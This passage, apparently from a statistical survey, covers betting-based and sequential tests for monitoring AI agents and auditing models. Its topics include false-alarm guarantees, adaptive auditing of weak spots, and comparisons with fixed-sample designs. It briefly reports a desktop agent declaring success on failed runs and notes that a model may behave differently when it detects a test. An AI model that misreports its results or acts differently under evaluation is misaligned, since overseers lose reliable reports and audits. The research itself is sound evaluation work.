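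In the mathematics experiment, a process reward model scored solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the MATH problems, and by the older Mistral 7B, which solved 26%. The simple thresholds competed well with E-valuator:

- **False alarms.** Every monitor stayed within its limit except the 1/α version of E-valuator, which exceeded it on Mistral at α = 5% and 10%.
- **Power.** The 1/α version caught the most wrong solutions at strict limits, but partly because it broke them. The held-out version and the stricter simple threshold caught about equally many.
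- **Speed.** The simple thresholds raised their alarms about halfway through a wrong solution, and E-valuator raised them later.

The difference in speed may be smaller than it appears, because each monitor's average covers only the wrong solutions it caught. Suppose two monitors catch the same 60 solutions when they are 50% complete, and one monitor catches another 20 when they are 90% complete. That monitor's average is 60%, compared with 50% for the other, although it caught the 60 shared solutions just as early.

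With Claude Haiku 4.5 and α at 10%, a monitor could stop 90 correct solutions in every 1,000 problems, and there are only about 100 wrong ones to catch.

On harmful text, the most powerful method depended on the dataset. FineHarm contains single answers, which its verifier scores token by token, and the simple thresholds caught more of the harmful answers than any other method. The other dataset consists of conversations in which people tried to provoke a model into harmful replies, and there the held-out version of E-valuator had the most power. Its classifiers can learn from the whole sequence of scores, while a single threshold ignores how the scores develop, which probably matters more when no individual score is decisive. On both datasets, the simple thresholds again raised their alarms earlier.

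A labelled batch can also guarantee a limit on the share of failures the monitor misses, which betting can't. Schirmer and colleagues did this by calibrating the threshold on failed runs, but this causes more false alarms.

### Why estimated densities can void the guarantee

The 1/α threshold requires the correct density p₁ in the denominator, and the team has only an estimate.

Suppose the verifier marks 20% of steps in successful runs as suspicious, but the team estimates this share at 15%. A suspicious step then multiplies the wealth by 3.33 and any other step by 0.588, so the expected wealth grows by about 14% per step. The underestimate does no harm in a three-step run, because the wealth reaches 20 only if all three steps are suspicious, which happens in 0.8% of successful runs. After 50 steps, however, the expected wealth is about 620 instead of 1. If a run could go on forever, the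 probability of a false alarm would be between 7% and 15% instead of at most 5%.

E-valuator's chess experiment fits this pattern. Games often lasted more than 50 moves, and the 1/α version exceeded its limit when α was small, which Sadhuka and colleagues attribute to errors in the estimated densities. They still suggest this version for agents that may run for a very long time, even though such errors then have the most steps over which to accumulate. On Mistral, the cause may have been that only a quarter of the solutions were correct, which left fewer examples for learning p₁. Errors in the densities don't affect the held-out version's guarantee, but they can reduce its power.

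*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) calculates how much such errors can matter in long runs. Its monitor watches a coding agent for up to 500 steps, using rules learned from past runs, such as combinations of tool errors and repeated actions. The monitor bets that the rules apply on more than 78% of steps, and with α at 1% it stops the agent when its wealth reaches 100. This takes 73 steps even if the rules apply at every step. If the average in successful runs could be as high as 80% instead of 78%, the paper's formula would raise the limit on the false-alarm rate from 1% to 19%.

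Chen and colleagues also allow 10% of successful runs to exceed the assumed average, so the intended limit on the false-alarm rate is about 11%, before adding any error from learning the rules. In a test on 120 programming tasks, the monitor stopped 29 of 98 failing runs and 3 of 22 successful ones, and saved 34% of the tokens. The observed false-alarm rate was therefore 13.6%, but with only 22 successful runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 35%.

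Batch calibration can work for long runs too. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, monitored an agent that operates a desktop computer, using signals such as the length of its output and phrases like "going in circles". They added up the evidence over time, as in CUSUM, and calibrated the alarm threshold on successful runs. With a false-alarm limit of 10%, the alarm caught 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended, and stopped 6.6% of successful runs. A betting version had a false-alarm rate of 9.7% and caught fewer failures, but earlier.

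### The verifier limits what any monitor can catch

Schirmer and colleagues also tested a signal that needs no separate verifier model, replacing the process reward model with the probability Mistral assigned to the least likely token in each step. At a false-alarm limit of 30%, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to around 50%. Stopping 30% of all solutions at random would catch 30% of the wrong ones. The choice of verifier also affected how much harmful text the monitors caught. On FineHarm, where the verifier had been trained for the task, they caught nearly all harmful answers. On the conversations, where the verifier was a general safety classifier, they caught less than 80%.

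A monitor that uses coarse scores may never raise an alarm. *PrefixGuard* (2026) sorted agents' progress into a few risk levels and calibrated an alarm with a 10% limit on false alarms. In 25 of 48 experiments, the monitor never raised an alarm on the test data. Too many successful runs had reached the highest risk level, so any threshold that could have caught failures would have exceeded the limit.

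Some failures are not visible in the scores. In Kumar and colleagues' desktop experiment, the agent declared success at the end of 64 of 71 failed runs. The monitor caught 61% of failures on tasks involving several applications, where the agent tended to struggle for a long time, but none on document or media-player tasks, where it usually finished quickly and confidently. In one case the agent carried out a wrong plan perfectly.

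### When past runs no longer resemble new ones

Runs of this kind suit batch calibration because they end and the team can collect hundreds with known outcomes, whereas a deployed model produces only one stream, with no earlier copies to calibrate on. A threshold from past runs may still fail when the runs change. When Kumar and colleagues gave their agent a stronger planning model and kept the old threshold, the false-alarm rate tripled. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates a separate threshold for each step of a robot's run, and also reports that its guarantee holds only approximately on new tasks.

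*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) also objects to batch-calibrated limits when the reasoning length or the signal's behaviour changes, and uses betting instead. E-valuator has this problem too, because both of its versions learn from past runs.

Recalibrating requires new successful runs, but the monitor makes these harder to collect. Once it stops a run, nobody can tell whether that run would have succeeded. If the team calibrates only on runs that finished, it leaves out the runs with the worst scores that would have succeeded, and the new threshold will stop too many good runs. Where it is safe, the team should therefore let a random sample of runs continue to the end despite any alarm, and calibrate on the successful runs in that sample.

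## What can be concluded when the auditor chooses test cases along the way?

So far, the evaluator has taken outputs as they came or drawn them at random. Testers who look for weaknesses instead try a few questions, notice where the answers are poor, ask more questions of that kind and stop when they have seen enough. Because an expert often has to mark each answer, many stop after 10 to 50 cases. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) work out what testers can conclude from such a search.

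### Why a hunt does not measure the average

Suppose a customer-service model fails on 40% of questions about refunds, which make up 5% of all questions, and on 4% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 5.8%. A tester who notices the problem and spends 40 of 50 cases on refunds will see about a third of all 50 fail. That rate depends on which cases the tester chose as well as on the model's quality.

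Automatic selection has the same effect. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) note in *Active Testing* that testing a model on the inputs it is least certain about will probably overestimate its loss, since those inputs tend to be harder than average. They correct the bias by giving less weight to cases that were more likely to be selected. If the tester had drawn each case from the refund questions with 80% probability, each refund case would get a weight of 0.05/0.8 = 0.0625 and each other case a weight of 0.95/0.2 = 4.75. The weighted failure rate would average 5.8%.

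With this correction, careful selection can give more accurate estimates than random sampling. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) typically reduced the estimation error by 25% to 50%. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) combines betting with adaptive querying to estimate an average score. But the correction requires known selection probabilities. When a tester follows hunches, nobody knows how likely each question was to be picked, and some questions had no chance of being picked.

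A hunt that finds nothing doesn't limit the average either. As Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out, failures may be concentrated in inputs that testers almost never try and users send all the time. A team therefore needs some reason to believe that its test cases resemble real use. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful requests with about 9,000 real user queries, and found the requests more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. (Real attacks may look more like the collections than ordinary queries do.)

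A fixed-sample test can still check a narrower claim, that the system fails at most 10% of the time on every type of question, if the tester commits to a number of cases in advance, say 50. If the claim is true, the chance of reaching any given number of failures is no higher than with 50 independent cases that each have a 10% chance of failure, however the tester picks the types. An ordinary count of failures therefore gives a valid test of the claim. But people who hunt for weak spots stop when they have found one or run out of ideas, rather than after a preset number of cases.

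### Two null hypotheses

Zhou and colleagues set up two claims for the same audit. In terms of failure rates, with ε as the tolerated rate, they are:

- **The model's null:** every subgroup that makes up at least a certain share of all cases, such as 5%, has a failure rate of at most ε.
- **The auditor's null:** the auditor's strategy finds a failing subgroup by case m at the latest, and every subgroup the auditor tests from then on has a failure rate above ε.

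Rejecting the model's null shows that the model has a weak spot, while rejecting the auditor's null shows only that the model has passed this audit. The number m limits how much the auditor can search.

At each step, the auditor picks a subgroup using all the results so far, draws a case from it at random and marks the output. Two betting games use these marks, and each starts with a wealth of 1. In the game against the model's null, the bets are on failures, starting with the first case, and each bet multiplies the wealth by the usual factor 1 + λₜ(zₜ − ε). In the game against the auditor's null, the bets are on passes, starting with case m, and the factor is 1 + λₜ(ε − zₜ), which was used earlier to certify a low risk. Zhou and colleagues write both games as likelihood ratios, which is equivalent for pass/fail marks. The audit ends when either wealth reaches 1/α.

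The guarantee still holds when the auditor chooses test cases along the way. Under the null hypothesis about the model, the next case has an expected loss of at most ε whichever subgroup the auditor picks, so the bet on failures never has an expected profit. Ordinary betting monitors already require this condition at each step. The auditor can be an algorithm or a person, and nobody has to write down the strategy. *GAAVI* (Cho, Dwivedi and Kallus, 2026) also tests a claim about all conditional averages at once, but its false-alarm limit is asymptotic and applies only after a minimum sample size, which is a serious restriction for an audit of 20 cases.

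With α at 5%, both games can use the full threshold of 20 because their nulls cannot both be true. One null is that no large subgroup fails too often, and the other is that the auditor is testing a large subgroup that does. At most one game can end in a false rejection, so the total error stays at 5%. Both nulls are false if the model has a weak spot that the auditor misses, and rejecting either one is then correct.

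The random draw within the subgroup is essential. Suppose one question in 200 always fails and all the others always pass. A subgroup that makes up 5% of all questions then has a failure rate of at most 10%, even if it contains every failing question, so the model's null is true for ε = 10%. But a tester who recognises the failing questions and submits five of them, with bets aimed at a failure rate of 20%, would reach a wealth of 32 and reject the true null.

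Testers who write their own questions cannot easily meet this condition, because they would have to produce a random sample of what users ask. Zhou and colleagues advise describing such an audit in terms of the questions the testers generated. A rejection then shows that the model does poorly on some group of inputs, but that group may make up less of real use than the chosen minimum share.

A rejection shows that at least one of the tested subgroups fails too often, but not which one. The auditor can look at where the wealth grew to find candidates, but needs a separate test on new cases to confirm any of them.

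### What a passed audit proves

No valid test can usefully certify a pass before case m. Two audits can have identical results until then, even if the auditor starts testing a failing subgroup at case m and stays with it in the first audit but never does so in the second. The auditor's null is true in the first audit, so a valid test may declare a pass before case m with a probability of at most 5%. Because the earlier results are identical, the same limit applies to the second audit, so the test does no better there than passing models at random 5% of the time.

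The audit also needs several cases after case m before it can pass the model. With a tolerated failure rate of 15%, as in one of the experiments, each case the model passes can multiply the wealth by at most 1/0.85. Reaching a wealth of 20 therefore takes at least 19 cases, so with m = 40 the audit can pass the model at case 58 at the earliest. A decision made after only 20 cases must be a rejection of the model.

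Zhou and colleagues also prove when a pass supports a conclusion about the whole model. They call a strategy asymptotically consistent if the auditor eventually tests only failing subgroups whenever any exist. For such an auditor, the two nulls become exact opposites as m grows without limit, so rejecting the auditor's null amounts to showing that the model has no weak spot of the specified size. An auditor can build such a strategy by drawing cases at random and training a second model to predict where failures occur. Bandit algorithms, which balance trying new options against returning to the most promising one, can also qualify.

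The theorem doesn't determine how large m has to be. If the weak spot covers 5% of cases, a random sample of 40 cases contains two from it on average, but 13% of such samples contain none, so even a consistent auditor may know nothing about the weak spot after 40 cases. Zhou and colleagues suggest a larger m for high-risk uses and rarer failures. To protect a typical user, a team can instead set m to the number of questions that such a user might try.

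### Where the fast decisions come from

In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated right and wrong answers to the 448 difficult science questions in GPQA instead of having a model answer them. They simulated more errors in chemistry and set the tolerated failure rate at 15%. Failure rates in chemistry were 60% to 75% in the most severe setting, 25% to 50% in the middle one, 23% to 40% in the mildest, and 4% to 8% when the simulated model had no weak spot. They ran each method 100 times, with at most 250 questions per run and m = 40.

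They compared four kinds of auditor:

- **Stratified:** sampled the known subgroups equally.
- **Pre-learned:** used 30 extra questions to learn where failures were likely, then kept that plan.
- **Adaptive:** retrained a small ensemble of neural networks after every answer and sampled where it predicted the most failures.
- **Oracle:** knew the weak spot from the start.

The adaptive auditor detected the weak spot much more often than the stratified and pre-learned ones. Its most powerful version learned how much to bet and spread its starting wealth over bets that open at different times (a Shiryaev–Roberts sum with shares adding up to 1). Spreading the wealth helps because an auditor loses money while still searching, as a monitor does before a late change. In the refund example, with a tolerated rate of 10% and a bet aimed at 20%, the number of refund questions needed rises from about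 15 to about 23 if the auditor first asks 20 questions about other matters.

The stratified auditor might have done better with a separate game for each subject. It used one game for all subjects, so passes in biology and physics reduced the winnings from chemistry. If it had averaged the wealth from separate games, a chemistry failure rate of 40% would have led to a rejection after about 67 questions, 22 of them in chemistry.

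Only the oracle reached its decisions after 15 to 25 questions. Deciding that quickly requires a severe weak spot and an auditor who knows where it is. Against a 15% limit, a correctly chosen bet needs about 16 questions if 40% of the answers fail, but about 89 if 25% fail. A hospital whose doctors already suspect a type of case might get close to the oracle's speed. A team without such knowledge will probably need more cases.

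The simulated weak spot was also easy to find, since chemistry makes up 42% of the questions. In the most severe setting, chemistry errors alone made the overall failure rate at least 25%. If the overall rate were 30%, a single test of 50 random questions would find a failure rate significantly above the 15% limit 78% of the time, without any search for weak spots. An experiment with simulated errors on bird photographs used a smaller weak spot, 18 of 200 species, and gave similar results.

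The other main experiment used real errors. A hospital's language-model pipeline had extracted 28 categories of information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing problems or substance use, from 81 clinical notes. Human annotations for all 2,268 combinations of note and category agreed with the pipeline 88% of the time, but agreement ranged from 58% for identifying high-priority patients to 100% for the date of last substance use. Zhou and colleagues tolerated disagreement on up to 17% of cases. Overall disagreement was 12%, so a test of overall performance should not have raised an alarm, even though disagreement exceeded the limit in 11 of the 28 categories.

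Here too, the adaptive auditor with learned bets and staggered starts rejected the model's null most often and with the fewest cases of any method except the oracle. It sampled weak categories more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled. However, the 40 runs all drew on the same 81 notes, so they show how much the results varied by chance between runs, not how the method would do at another hospital. The weak categories also made up 39% of all comparisons, and neither main experiment shows how long an adaptive auditor needs to find a weak spot close to the 5% minimum.

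### A weak auditor passes a weak model

In the GPQA experiment, the stratified and pre-learned auditors frequently passed models with a weak spot in chemistry. The auditors' strategies had failed to settle on a failing subgroup, so these passes were not statistical errors. The same can easily happen in the refund example, where a tester who never asks about refunds sees a failure rate of 4%. With a bet on passes aimed at 5%, the model passes the audit about 124 cases after the budget runs out. Customers still get wrong answers about refunds 40% of the time, even though the 5% error limit holds.

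An auditor who is better at finding hard questions takes longer to pass a sound model. Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 15%. If the model fails 4% of the questions the auditor picks, a bet tuned to that rate needs about 47 questions to pass the model. If the auditor finds harder questions, which the model fails 8% of the time, a bet tuned to that rate needs about 133. Zhou and colleagues observed this pattern when the simulated model had no weak spot. A quick pass can therefore mean that the auditor chose easy cases.

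Changing m does little to solve the problem. Results were similar with m at 10, 40 and 70, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign that the choice is not critical. That holds for the ranking of the methods, but an auditor who never looks in the right place will still pass the system under a larger budget, only later.

The same caution applies to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks does not show that the risks are low. It adds that the results can depend on the team's make-up and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools.

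A team can measure how good its auditor is. Kaur recommends a positive control, a model known to have the flaw, on which the team runs the same audit several times. If the audit detects the flaw with probability q₁ and raises an alarm on an acceptable model with probability q₀, an audit without an alarm multiplies the odds that the flaw is present by

(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

Suppose the probability of a flaw is 50% before the audit and q₀ is 5%. If the auditor finds the planted flaw in 90% of trials, an audit without an alarm lowers that probability to about 10%. If the auditor finds it in 20% of trials, the probability falls only to 46%.

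In this calculation, Kaur counts a whole hunt as one trial, even if it contains a hundred questions, because each question depends on the answers before it. In the betting test, each question can count as evidence against the model. To build up evidence in the model's favour, the team has to repeat the hunt from the start with a different tester or random seed.

The planted flaw must also resemble the flaws the team fears. An auditor who reliably finds errors in chemistry may still miss a failure that appears only in long conversations. Kaur adds that a model may behave differently when it detects a test, so the detection rate measured on the control may overstate how often the auditor would find flaws in the real model.

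## How does the sample size compare with a fixed-sample test in theory?

To plan a fixed-sample test, an evaluator chooses a type I error rate, a violation worth detecting and the power to detect it, which together determine the number of cases. A betting test needs only a type I error rate and a bet, but nobody knows in advance when it will stop. On average, a betting test usually needs fewer cases to raise an alarm than a fixed-sample test. If both have to stop at the same number of cases, the fixed-sample test usually has more power.

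### The two formulas

Suppose losses are pass/fail marks, ε is the tolerated failure rate and q is the failure rate the team wants to detect. A fixed-sample test then needs about

N ≈ ((a√(ε(1 − ε)) + b√(q(1 − q))) / (q − ε))²

answers. Here a is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test, and b is 0.842 for a power of 80% or 1.282 for 90%. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in a statistics handbook from the US standards agency, works through the same case as the running example, a rise from 10% to 20%. It arrives at 102 answers for 90% power, or 112 with a correction for the fact that failures come in whole numbers. For 80% power the formula gives 69. Exact binomial probabilities give 109 answers, with an alarm at 17 failures, for 90% power, and 78 answers, with an alarm at 13, for 80%.

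For the bet aimed at 20%, the earlier formula ln(1/α)/g, where g is the growth rate, gives an average of 67 answers. Including the overshoot above the threshold of 20 raises this to about 74. The table compares this bet with both fixed-sample tests. The averages in its last column come from the formula, so the true values are about a tenth higher.

| True failure rate | Power, 78 answers | Power, 109 answers | Bet: alarm within 109 answers | Bet: average answers to alarm |
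|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% (false alarms) | 4.3% (false alarms) | 3% (false alarms) | usually never |
| 15% | 39% | 47% | 34% | 780 |
| 20% | 81% | 90% | 81% | 67 |
| 30% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 24 |
| 40% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 15 |

Betting saves the most samples when the failure rate is higher than planned. At a failure rate of 40%, the fixed-sample test still collects all 109 answers, while the betting test stops after about 15. At 15%, the bet is poorly matched to the failure rate, and the betting test takes far longer than a fixed-sample test planned for that rate, which would need about 360 answers for 90% power. If the model fails on exactly 10% of answers, the betting test has a 96% chance of never stopping.

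The fixed-sample formula depends on power, but the formula for the bet does not, because a correctly aimed bet eventually detects the violation. The saving therefore depends on the power the team would have required of a fixed-sample test. For small violations, the ratio of the bet's average sample size to the fixed sample size is close to 2 ln(1/α)/(a + b)², whatever the size of the violation. At α = 5%, this ratio is 97% for a power of 80%, 70% for 90% and 55% for 95%. A team that would accept a power below about 79% saves no answers on average, even if it knows the violation in advance. At a true failure rate of 20%, a bettor who has to learn the rate needs about 120 answers, more than the 109 that the fixed-sample test needs.

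The number of answers before an alarm also varies widely around its average. At a 20% failure rate, half of all alarms come within 55 answers, but one stream in five has raised no alarm after 109, and one in ten has raised none after about 150. The standard deviation of 60 answers given earlier comes from a normal approximation in *Optimal Betting* (2025), √(v ln(1/α)/g³), where v is the variance of the change in log-wealth per answer.

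### The smallest possible average

Wald's sequential probability ratio test uses the same wealth as the bet aimed at 20%, but it also stops and accepts the model if the wealth falls to a lower limit. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that without this limit, it is the betting test. Suppose the team sets the limit at 0.1. This cannot add false alarms, because it only ends some streams sooner. It can miss violations, but Ville's inequality limits the probability of this. If the true failure rate is 20%, the reciprocal of the wealth is a test martingale, so the probability that it reaches 10 and the team wrongly accepts the model is at most 10%.

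With limits of 20 and 0.1, the test needs about 62 answers on average if the true rate is 20%, and about 59 if it is 10%. Its power is at least 90%, and a fixed-sample test with that power needs 109 answers in both cases. Agrawal and colleagues recall that Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same type I error and power needs fewer observations on average. The result covers both failure rates at once. (An average of 62 does not contradict the earlier lower bound of 67, which applies only to tests that are certain to detect the violation eventually.)

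The theorem assumes independent observations and exactly two candidate failure rates. If the true rate lies between them, wealth may not rise or fall steadily, and the test can take a long time to stop. Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov (2021), in *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem*, calculated exact sample sizes for testing a failure rate of 10% against 20%. The table shows the sample sizes when the true rate is about 14%.

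| Limit on each type of error | Fixed sample size | Wald's test, average | Wald's test, exceeded by 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 135 | 107 | 410 |
| 0.5% | 328 | 343 | 1,337 |
| 0.05% | 541 | 706 | 2,759 |

At strict error limits, Wald's test thus needs more observations on average than the fixed-sample test, and an unlucky run can take four or five times as many. Novikov and colleagues also computed the tests that minimize the worst-case average sample size. At the 0.5% limits, that average is 247 observations, and the test never needs more than 549. They attach limited practical importance to the worst case because it occurs at a rate of about 14%, where the test is equally likely to accept or reject. A team that tolerates a rate of 10% but not 20% may not mind which answer it gets at 14%, but it still has to do the reviews.

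### Power when both tests stop at the same number

Betting looks much worse if the team has to stop at a fixed N. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) tests whether a normal mean is zero when it is really 0.3 standard deviations, with N = 100 and α = 5%. The ordinary test has 91% power. A bet based on the true mean has a 79% chance of rejecting at some point within the 100 observations, and a bet that estimates the mean as data arrive has only a 47% chance. The running example shows a similar gap for a correctly aimed bet, which has 81% power with at most 109 answers, compared with 90% for the ordinary test.

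The false-alarm rates explain the gap. By answer 109, the bet has raised false alarms on about 3% of acceptable streams, out of the 5% it is allowed. The rest of the allowance is for later answers, which the team will never collect. Koning and van Meer show that growth-optimal bets on independent data generally behave like a fixed-sample test with a huge N and a tiny α, so they are optimized for much stronger evidence than a 5% test requires.

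*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) reports an even larger gap. In its example, where the true mean is 0.13 standard deviations and N is 500, the fixed-sample test has a power of 90% and the betting test has 44%, even with ten extra observations. Most of this difference comes from the choice of bet. The money is spread over possible means according to a standard normal distribution, so most of it is bet on effects several times larger than the true one, in either direction. A bet aimed at 0.13 would have had a power of about 80%. Holmes and Walker also state that existing anytime-valid methods often need nearly twice the sample to match the power of a fixed-sample test. By contrast, the correctly aimed bet in the running example needs a maximum of about 150 answers instead of 109, an increase of about 40%.

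Some published power figures understate what a betting test can do. In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models and Regression-Adjusted Causal Inference* (2024), Lindon, Ham and colleagues planned a fixed-sample test that needed 2,676 observations for 95% power at α = 1%. They report 73% power for the sequential test at the same sample size, but this figure counts only rejections at observation 2,676 and ignores any earlier ones. When the sequential test could stop at any time and had no maximum sample size, it needed 1,806 observations on average, with a median of 1,616. When the effect was twice as large as planned, it needed 515, fewer than the roughly 670 required by a fixed-sample test planned for that larger effect, even though the sequential test's settings still assumed the smaller one.

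Whether it is fair to cut off a bet at N depends on why the team would stop there. If N only came from a power calculation, the comparison is unfair to betting, because the team could continue and later detect another 19% of the violations in the running example. If the money runs out at N, the loss of power is real, but a growth-optimal bet was then the wrong choice, so the comparison is weak evidence about betting in general. A randomised decision at the end recovers part of the loss, raising power from 79% to 84% in Koning and van Meer's example. The team can recover more by taking N into account when it chooses its bets. *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment* (2026) does this for trials with pass/fail outcomes. It computes each bet from the current wealth and the maximum sample size, either to maximise power or to minimise the expected sample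 size.

### Tracking the decision of the fixed-sample test

A team can also keep the fixed-sample test and track how likely it is to end in an alarm. Suppose the plan is 109 answers with an alarm at 17 failures. After each answer, the team calculates the probability that the final count will reach 17 if each remaining answer has a 10% chance of failing. Before the first answer, this probability is 4.3%. If 14 of the first 60 answers fail, the count reaches 17 if at least 3 of the remaining 49 fail, which has a probability of 88%. If 15 of the first 60 fail, the probability is 96%.

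Dividing this probability by its starting value gives the price of a ticket like the one in the earlier example of betting against a deadline, so the ratio is a test martingale if the true failure rate is 10%. Koning and van Meer prove that this construction works for every valid fixed-sample test of a single null distribution, and that it matches the original test exactly at N. They also prove the converse, that every anytime-valid test that cannot be improved tracks some final test in this way.

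The title *Anytime Validity is Free* needs qualification. With normally distributed data, the probability that the fixed-sample test will reject, calculated under the null hypothesis, stays below 1 until the last observation, because an extreme final value could still reverse the result. Monitoring this probability does not raise the false-alarm rate, but rejecting before it reaches 1 can. In 1982, Lan, Simon and Halperin proposed rejecting as soon as it passes a threshold γ, a method known as stochastic curtailment. The false-alarm rate can then rise as high as the starting probability divided by γ.

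In the running example, the team can set γ at 0.864 and stay within its 5% limit, because the fixed-sample test uses only 4.3%. The alarm then sounds if the 14th failure arrives by answer 61, the 15th by answer 75 or the 16th by answer 90. At a true failure rate of 20%, this tracking monitor has a power of 90% and needs about 75 answers on average. That is practically the same average as the open-ended bet, but the monitor always stops by answer 109. The bet is faster when the violation is severe. At a failure rate of 40%, it needs about 16 answers, compared with about 30 for the tracking monitor.

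A fixed-sample test that already uses its full 5% false-positive allowance has to become slightly stricter. Holmes and Walker plan the final test at 4.75% and reject when the probability reaches 95%. This lowers the power from 90% to 89.5%, or requires about 2% more observations to keep it at 90%. The table shows their simulations for a one-sided test of a normal mean with 90% power.

| Fixed sample size | Maximum with tracking | Average when the effect is real | Middle half of stopping times |
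|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 102 | 81 | 70–95 |
| 500 | 509 | 400 | 342–467 |
| 1,000 | 1,017 | 799 | 681–934 |

The average saving is about 20%, and Holmes and Walker find savings of around 25% in some other settings. A lower threshold saves more observations but reduces power. With N = 500 and γ = 0.1, the average falls to 244 observations and the power to 82%. Holmes and Walker also point out that the limit from the martingale inequality is stricter than necessary. For the test planned at 4.75%, a threshold of 0.88 keeps false alarms at 5% in simulation and allows earlier alarms than 0.95.

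Holmes and Walker illustrated the method by reanalysing a 19,397-patient trial of aspirin after strokes. The probability passed 95% after 7 months of a 15-month analysis period.

The method requires a planned maximum and a null distribution that the team knows or can simulate. Pass/fail marks meet the second condition. As with a betting test, failures may depend on one another as long as no answer has a conditional failure probability above 10%. Partial scores are harder because many distributions have a mean of 10%, and the null hypothesis does not determine which one to simulate. A betting test is valid for all of them. If the team compares two models whose common failure rate is unknown, Holmes and Walker estimate that rate from the data so far and use a normal approximation, so the error limit is approximate.

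Koning and van Meer describe how testing can continue after an unplanned stop. If the team has to stop after 60 answers with the probability at 88%, anyone can start a new test on fresh data with 88% as its significance level, and the two stages together still have a type I error of at most 4.3%. But if the team reaches answer 109 with only 16 failures, the probability is zero and no later data can raise it, whereas the open-ended bet would still have some wealth left. For this reason, they do not recommend that everyone switch to tests built from classical ones.

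### A few planned looks

Group sequential designs lie between the fixed-sample test and continuous tracking. In the running example, the team adds one extra look after 55 answers and raises the alarm if at least 12 have failed. Otherwise it continues to 109 answers and uses the usual limit of 17 failures. The total false-alarm rate is 4.5%, which is still within the allowed rate. At a true failure rate of 20%, the team detects 42% of violations at the first look, so the average number of answers needed falls from 109 to 86, and the power remains at least 90%.

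With more looks, the average sample size gets closer to that of continuous tracking. Group sequential thresholds are usually strict at early looks and milder at later ones, whereas a betting test uses the same threshold at every look (*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, 2026). According to *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026), Sokolova and Sokolov compared the two on trials with two groups and binary outcomes, and found that calibrated group sequential designs had the highest power and that e-values had a moderate loss of power.

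Planned looks suit an evaluation whose labels arrive in batches, because a test that can stop between batches has no advantage there. They are less suitable if the schedule may change. Adaptive designs, developed for trials, let investigators change the sample size and the number of stages after seeing interim data, without a rule fixed in advance. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* shows that the main tools of adaptive designs are formally equivalent to anytime-valid tests built from e-values.

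### Stopping when the model is probably fine

Early alarms save almost no answers when there is no violation. At a true failure rate of 10%, the tracking monitor needs about 108 of its 109 answers on average, and the open-ended bet usually never stops. A team that mostly tests acceptable models therefore needs a rule for stopping when an alarm looks unlikely, which trial statisticians call stopping for futility.

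With a planned maximum, the simplest rule is to stop when an alarm has become impossible. If only 7 of the first 100 answers have failed, there cannot be 17 failures by answer 109. In a bet designed for a deadline, the wealth is then zero. This rule usually takes effect only near the end, so it saves little. A stronger rule is to stop when an alarm would be unlikely even if the violation were real. If only 3 of the first 60 answers have failed, and the model fails on 20% of the rest, the probability of reaching 17 failures is only about 10%, so the team might reasonably stop. Stopping early without an alarm cannot increase the false-alarm rate, but doing so while an alarm is still possible reduces power.

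The lower limit in Wald's test is the same kind of rule for an open-ended bet. The next table compares all these designs in the running example. The averages for the bets include the overshoot.

| Design | Maximum | Average at 10% | Average at 20% | Average at 40% | Power at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-sample test | 109 | 109 | 109 | 109 | 90% |
| One extra look at 55 | 109 | 109 | 86 | 55 | at least 90% |
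| Tracking the fixed-sample test | 109 | 108 | 75 | 30 | 90% |
| Bet aimed at 20% | none | usually never stops | 74 | 16 | 100% |
| Same bet, stopping at a wealth of 0.1 | none | 59 | 62 | 16 | at least 90% |

If one model in ten fails on 20% of answers and the others fail on exactly 10%, tracking needs about 105 answers per model and the bet with a lower limit needs about 59. When violations are rare, most of the saving comes from clearing acceptable models sooner. Wald's test therefore suits a team that must screen many models, can state the violation it fears and can tolerate an occasional long run.

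If the number of labels is strictly limited and the null distribution is known, tracking or a few planned looks is the better choice. If all the labels arrive together, a fixed-sample test does just as well. An open-ended bet is best when monitoring has no planned end, when violations may be much worse than expected, or when partial scores make it impossible to simulate the null distribution. It is a poor choice when the violation is mild and the deadline is tight, especially if the bettor also has to learn how large the violation is.

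## What have comparisons on real models found?

In published comparisons on real models, sequential tests usually need fewer cases than the methods they are compared with. However, none of the main studies includes the comparison that matters most in theory, which is with a single test on a sample of the right size. Many of the reported savings also come mostly from choosing informative cases or using easily obtained predictions, rather than from stopping early. A batch evaluation can use both techniques.

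### Fairness audits

In an early comparison from 2023, Chugg and colleagues trained models on credit, census and health-insurance data and tested whether each model gave two groups of people the same average prediction. None of the models did. The gap was about 3 percentage points on the credit data and 6 on the insurance data.

The betting test was compared with a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one. Two versions of the permutation test were run on each successive batch of predictions. The uncorrected version tested every batch at the full level α. The corrected version tested the first batch at α/2, the second at α/4, the third at α/8 and so on, which keeps the total false-alarm rate below α.

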